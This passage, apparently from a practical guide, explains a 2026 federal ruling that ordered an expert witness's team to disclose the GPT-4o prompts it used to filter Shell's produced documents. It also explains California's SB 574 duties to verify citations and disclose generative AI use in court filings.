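The rules are different when a search helps to produce expert testimony. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, and hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, as an expert witness. The case was first known as *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, and the latest ruling is titled *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon Enterprises*.

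Oreskes's assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter the documents the defendants had produced. According to CLF, he ran the model in a dedicated Microsoft Azure environment, and it returned lists of Bates numbers, the serial numbers lawyers put on produced documents. Oreskes then reviewed the results. In her September 2025 testimony, quoted in Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), she described using "AI as a sieve" to find documents that could be relevant to a question.

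A list of Bates numbers lets the expert open each selected document, so she does not have to rely on a summary that might contain invented passages. The list does not show which documents the model left out. Shell asked for a list of all the documents that CLF had made available to any AI tool, but Alston & Bird report that CLF declined to provide one. Without it, Shell could not tell whether a particular document had been available to the model but not selected, or had never been available to it.

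On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose the prompts and queries that Oreskes or her team used to produce her report. He reasoned that the way they narrowed down the defendants' documents was part of her methodology, which an opponent may examine. CLF argued that a 2024 agreement limiting expert discovery protected the prompts as a kind of note. Farrish replied that the agreement, which did not mention AI, was not clear enough to exclude material that Shell could otherwise obtain. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) describes the order as apparently the first federal decision to require an expert to disclose AI prompts.

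The district court paused the order on June 3 while it considered CLF's objections. In November, District Judge Vernon Oliver rejected all of them and added a separate reason for disclosure. An expert's report must include the basis for her opinions, and Oliver held that this basis includes prompts that determine which documents she reviews. Minerva26's case summary gives November 6 and 11 as the signing dates, but its timeline dates the ruling November 20. CLF has until December 18, 2026, to comply.

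The ruling makes sense because a prompt can skew which documents an expert sees. Suppose someone prompts a model to find evidence that a company ignored a risk. An expert who reads only the results may conclude that the company routinely ignored it, even if hundreds of other emails show people taking precautions. She could read every selected document accurately and still be wrong about the company. An opponent who sees the prompt can investigate whether this happened.

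CLF may be unable to disclose everything. Kaurov stated in a declaration that he had used prompts interactively and had not kept a complete log of prompts and outputs. Farrish's order allowed for this by requiring a signed statement of a diligent search if CLF found nothing more, according to The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026). He imposed no sanctions, although Shell had requested them. It is still undecided whether the missing records will weaken Oreskes's testimony.

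The same source notes that Farrish did not decide whether a party must disclose its lawyers' prompts, or how privilege and work product apply to them. A lawyer who privately questions a RAG tool to prepare for a deposition is in a different position from a testifying expert. But Oliver's reasoning seems to apply to an expert who uses such a tool to choose her documents, because her question and the searches the tool writes from it determine what she sees.

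Such an expert should save each question, the tool's searches, the list of retrieved documents and a record of what the index contained at the time. The same question may produce a different result months later because the answer can vary, the company may have added documents, or the vendor may have changed the model.

### AI summaries in California court filings

California's Senate Bill 574, signed on September 30, 2026, turns some of these practices into statutory duties from January 1, 2027. According to Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026), much of the law restates existing professional duties, but two requirements are significant changes. Lawyers must personally verify citations in papers they file with California courts, and they must tell the court when they have used generative AI for a document they submit.

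Suppose a lawyer asks a RAG tool to summarize what Olsen knew about the seal and wants to use the answer in a motion. The law would affect the work as follows.

| Duty | In the valve case |
|---|---|
| Personally verify every citation | A lawyer responsible for the motion checks that Reyes's email exists and supports the sentence that cites it |
| Take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct errors | The lawyer deletes the claim that Olsen refused to delay the shipment, even though it has no citation |
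| Disclose the use of generative AI to the court | The lawyer tells the court that AI helped to prepare the motion |
| Protect confidential information | The lawyer puts the company's emails only into a system that restricts access to authorized people with a duty of confidentiality |
| Exercise professional judgment | The lawyer decides what the evidence proves |

The citation rule covers "any citations", whether or not AI supplied them. That wording seems to cover references to emails and testimony as well as court decisions, although no court has yet interpreted it. The law does not define personal verification. The safest approach is to open the source and read enough to understand the cited passage, especially since a tool can link a true statement to the wrong document.

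The duty to verify AI output is broader than the citation rule. It applies whenever a lawyer uses generative AI in legal practice, so it would seem to cover an internal chronology or the labels from a per-document review. The law requires reasonable steps, so a lawyer could validate a large review by sampling instead of rereading every document. For a motion with 20 factual claims, checking all 20 is much more realistic. The duty would also cover invented testimony like that in the *Sandoval* brief, even if a court later limited the citation rule to legal authorities.

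Arnold & Porter notes that the law does not specify how to disclose AI use or how much use triggers the duty. It is therefore unclear whether a lawyer who used a RAG tool only to find an email, then read the email and wrote the entire motion, must disclose the tool. The firm recommends a standard statement that lawyers can adapt for each filing. Law firms also have a direct interest in the checks, because they are normally jointly responsible when their lawyers violate the citation rule. The separate AI duties have no equivalent provision for joint responsibility.

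None of these checks would reveal a document that the search missed, such as the lab report. The new law preserves the duties of competence and diligence, which may require the lawyer to search again before telling the court that Olsen had heard only one engineer's worry.
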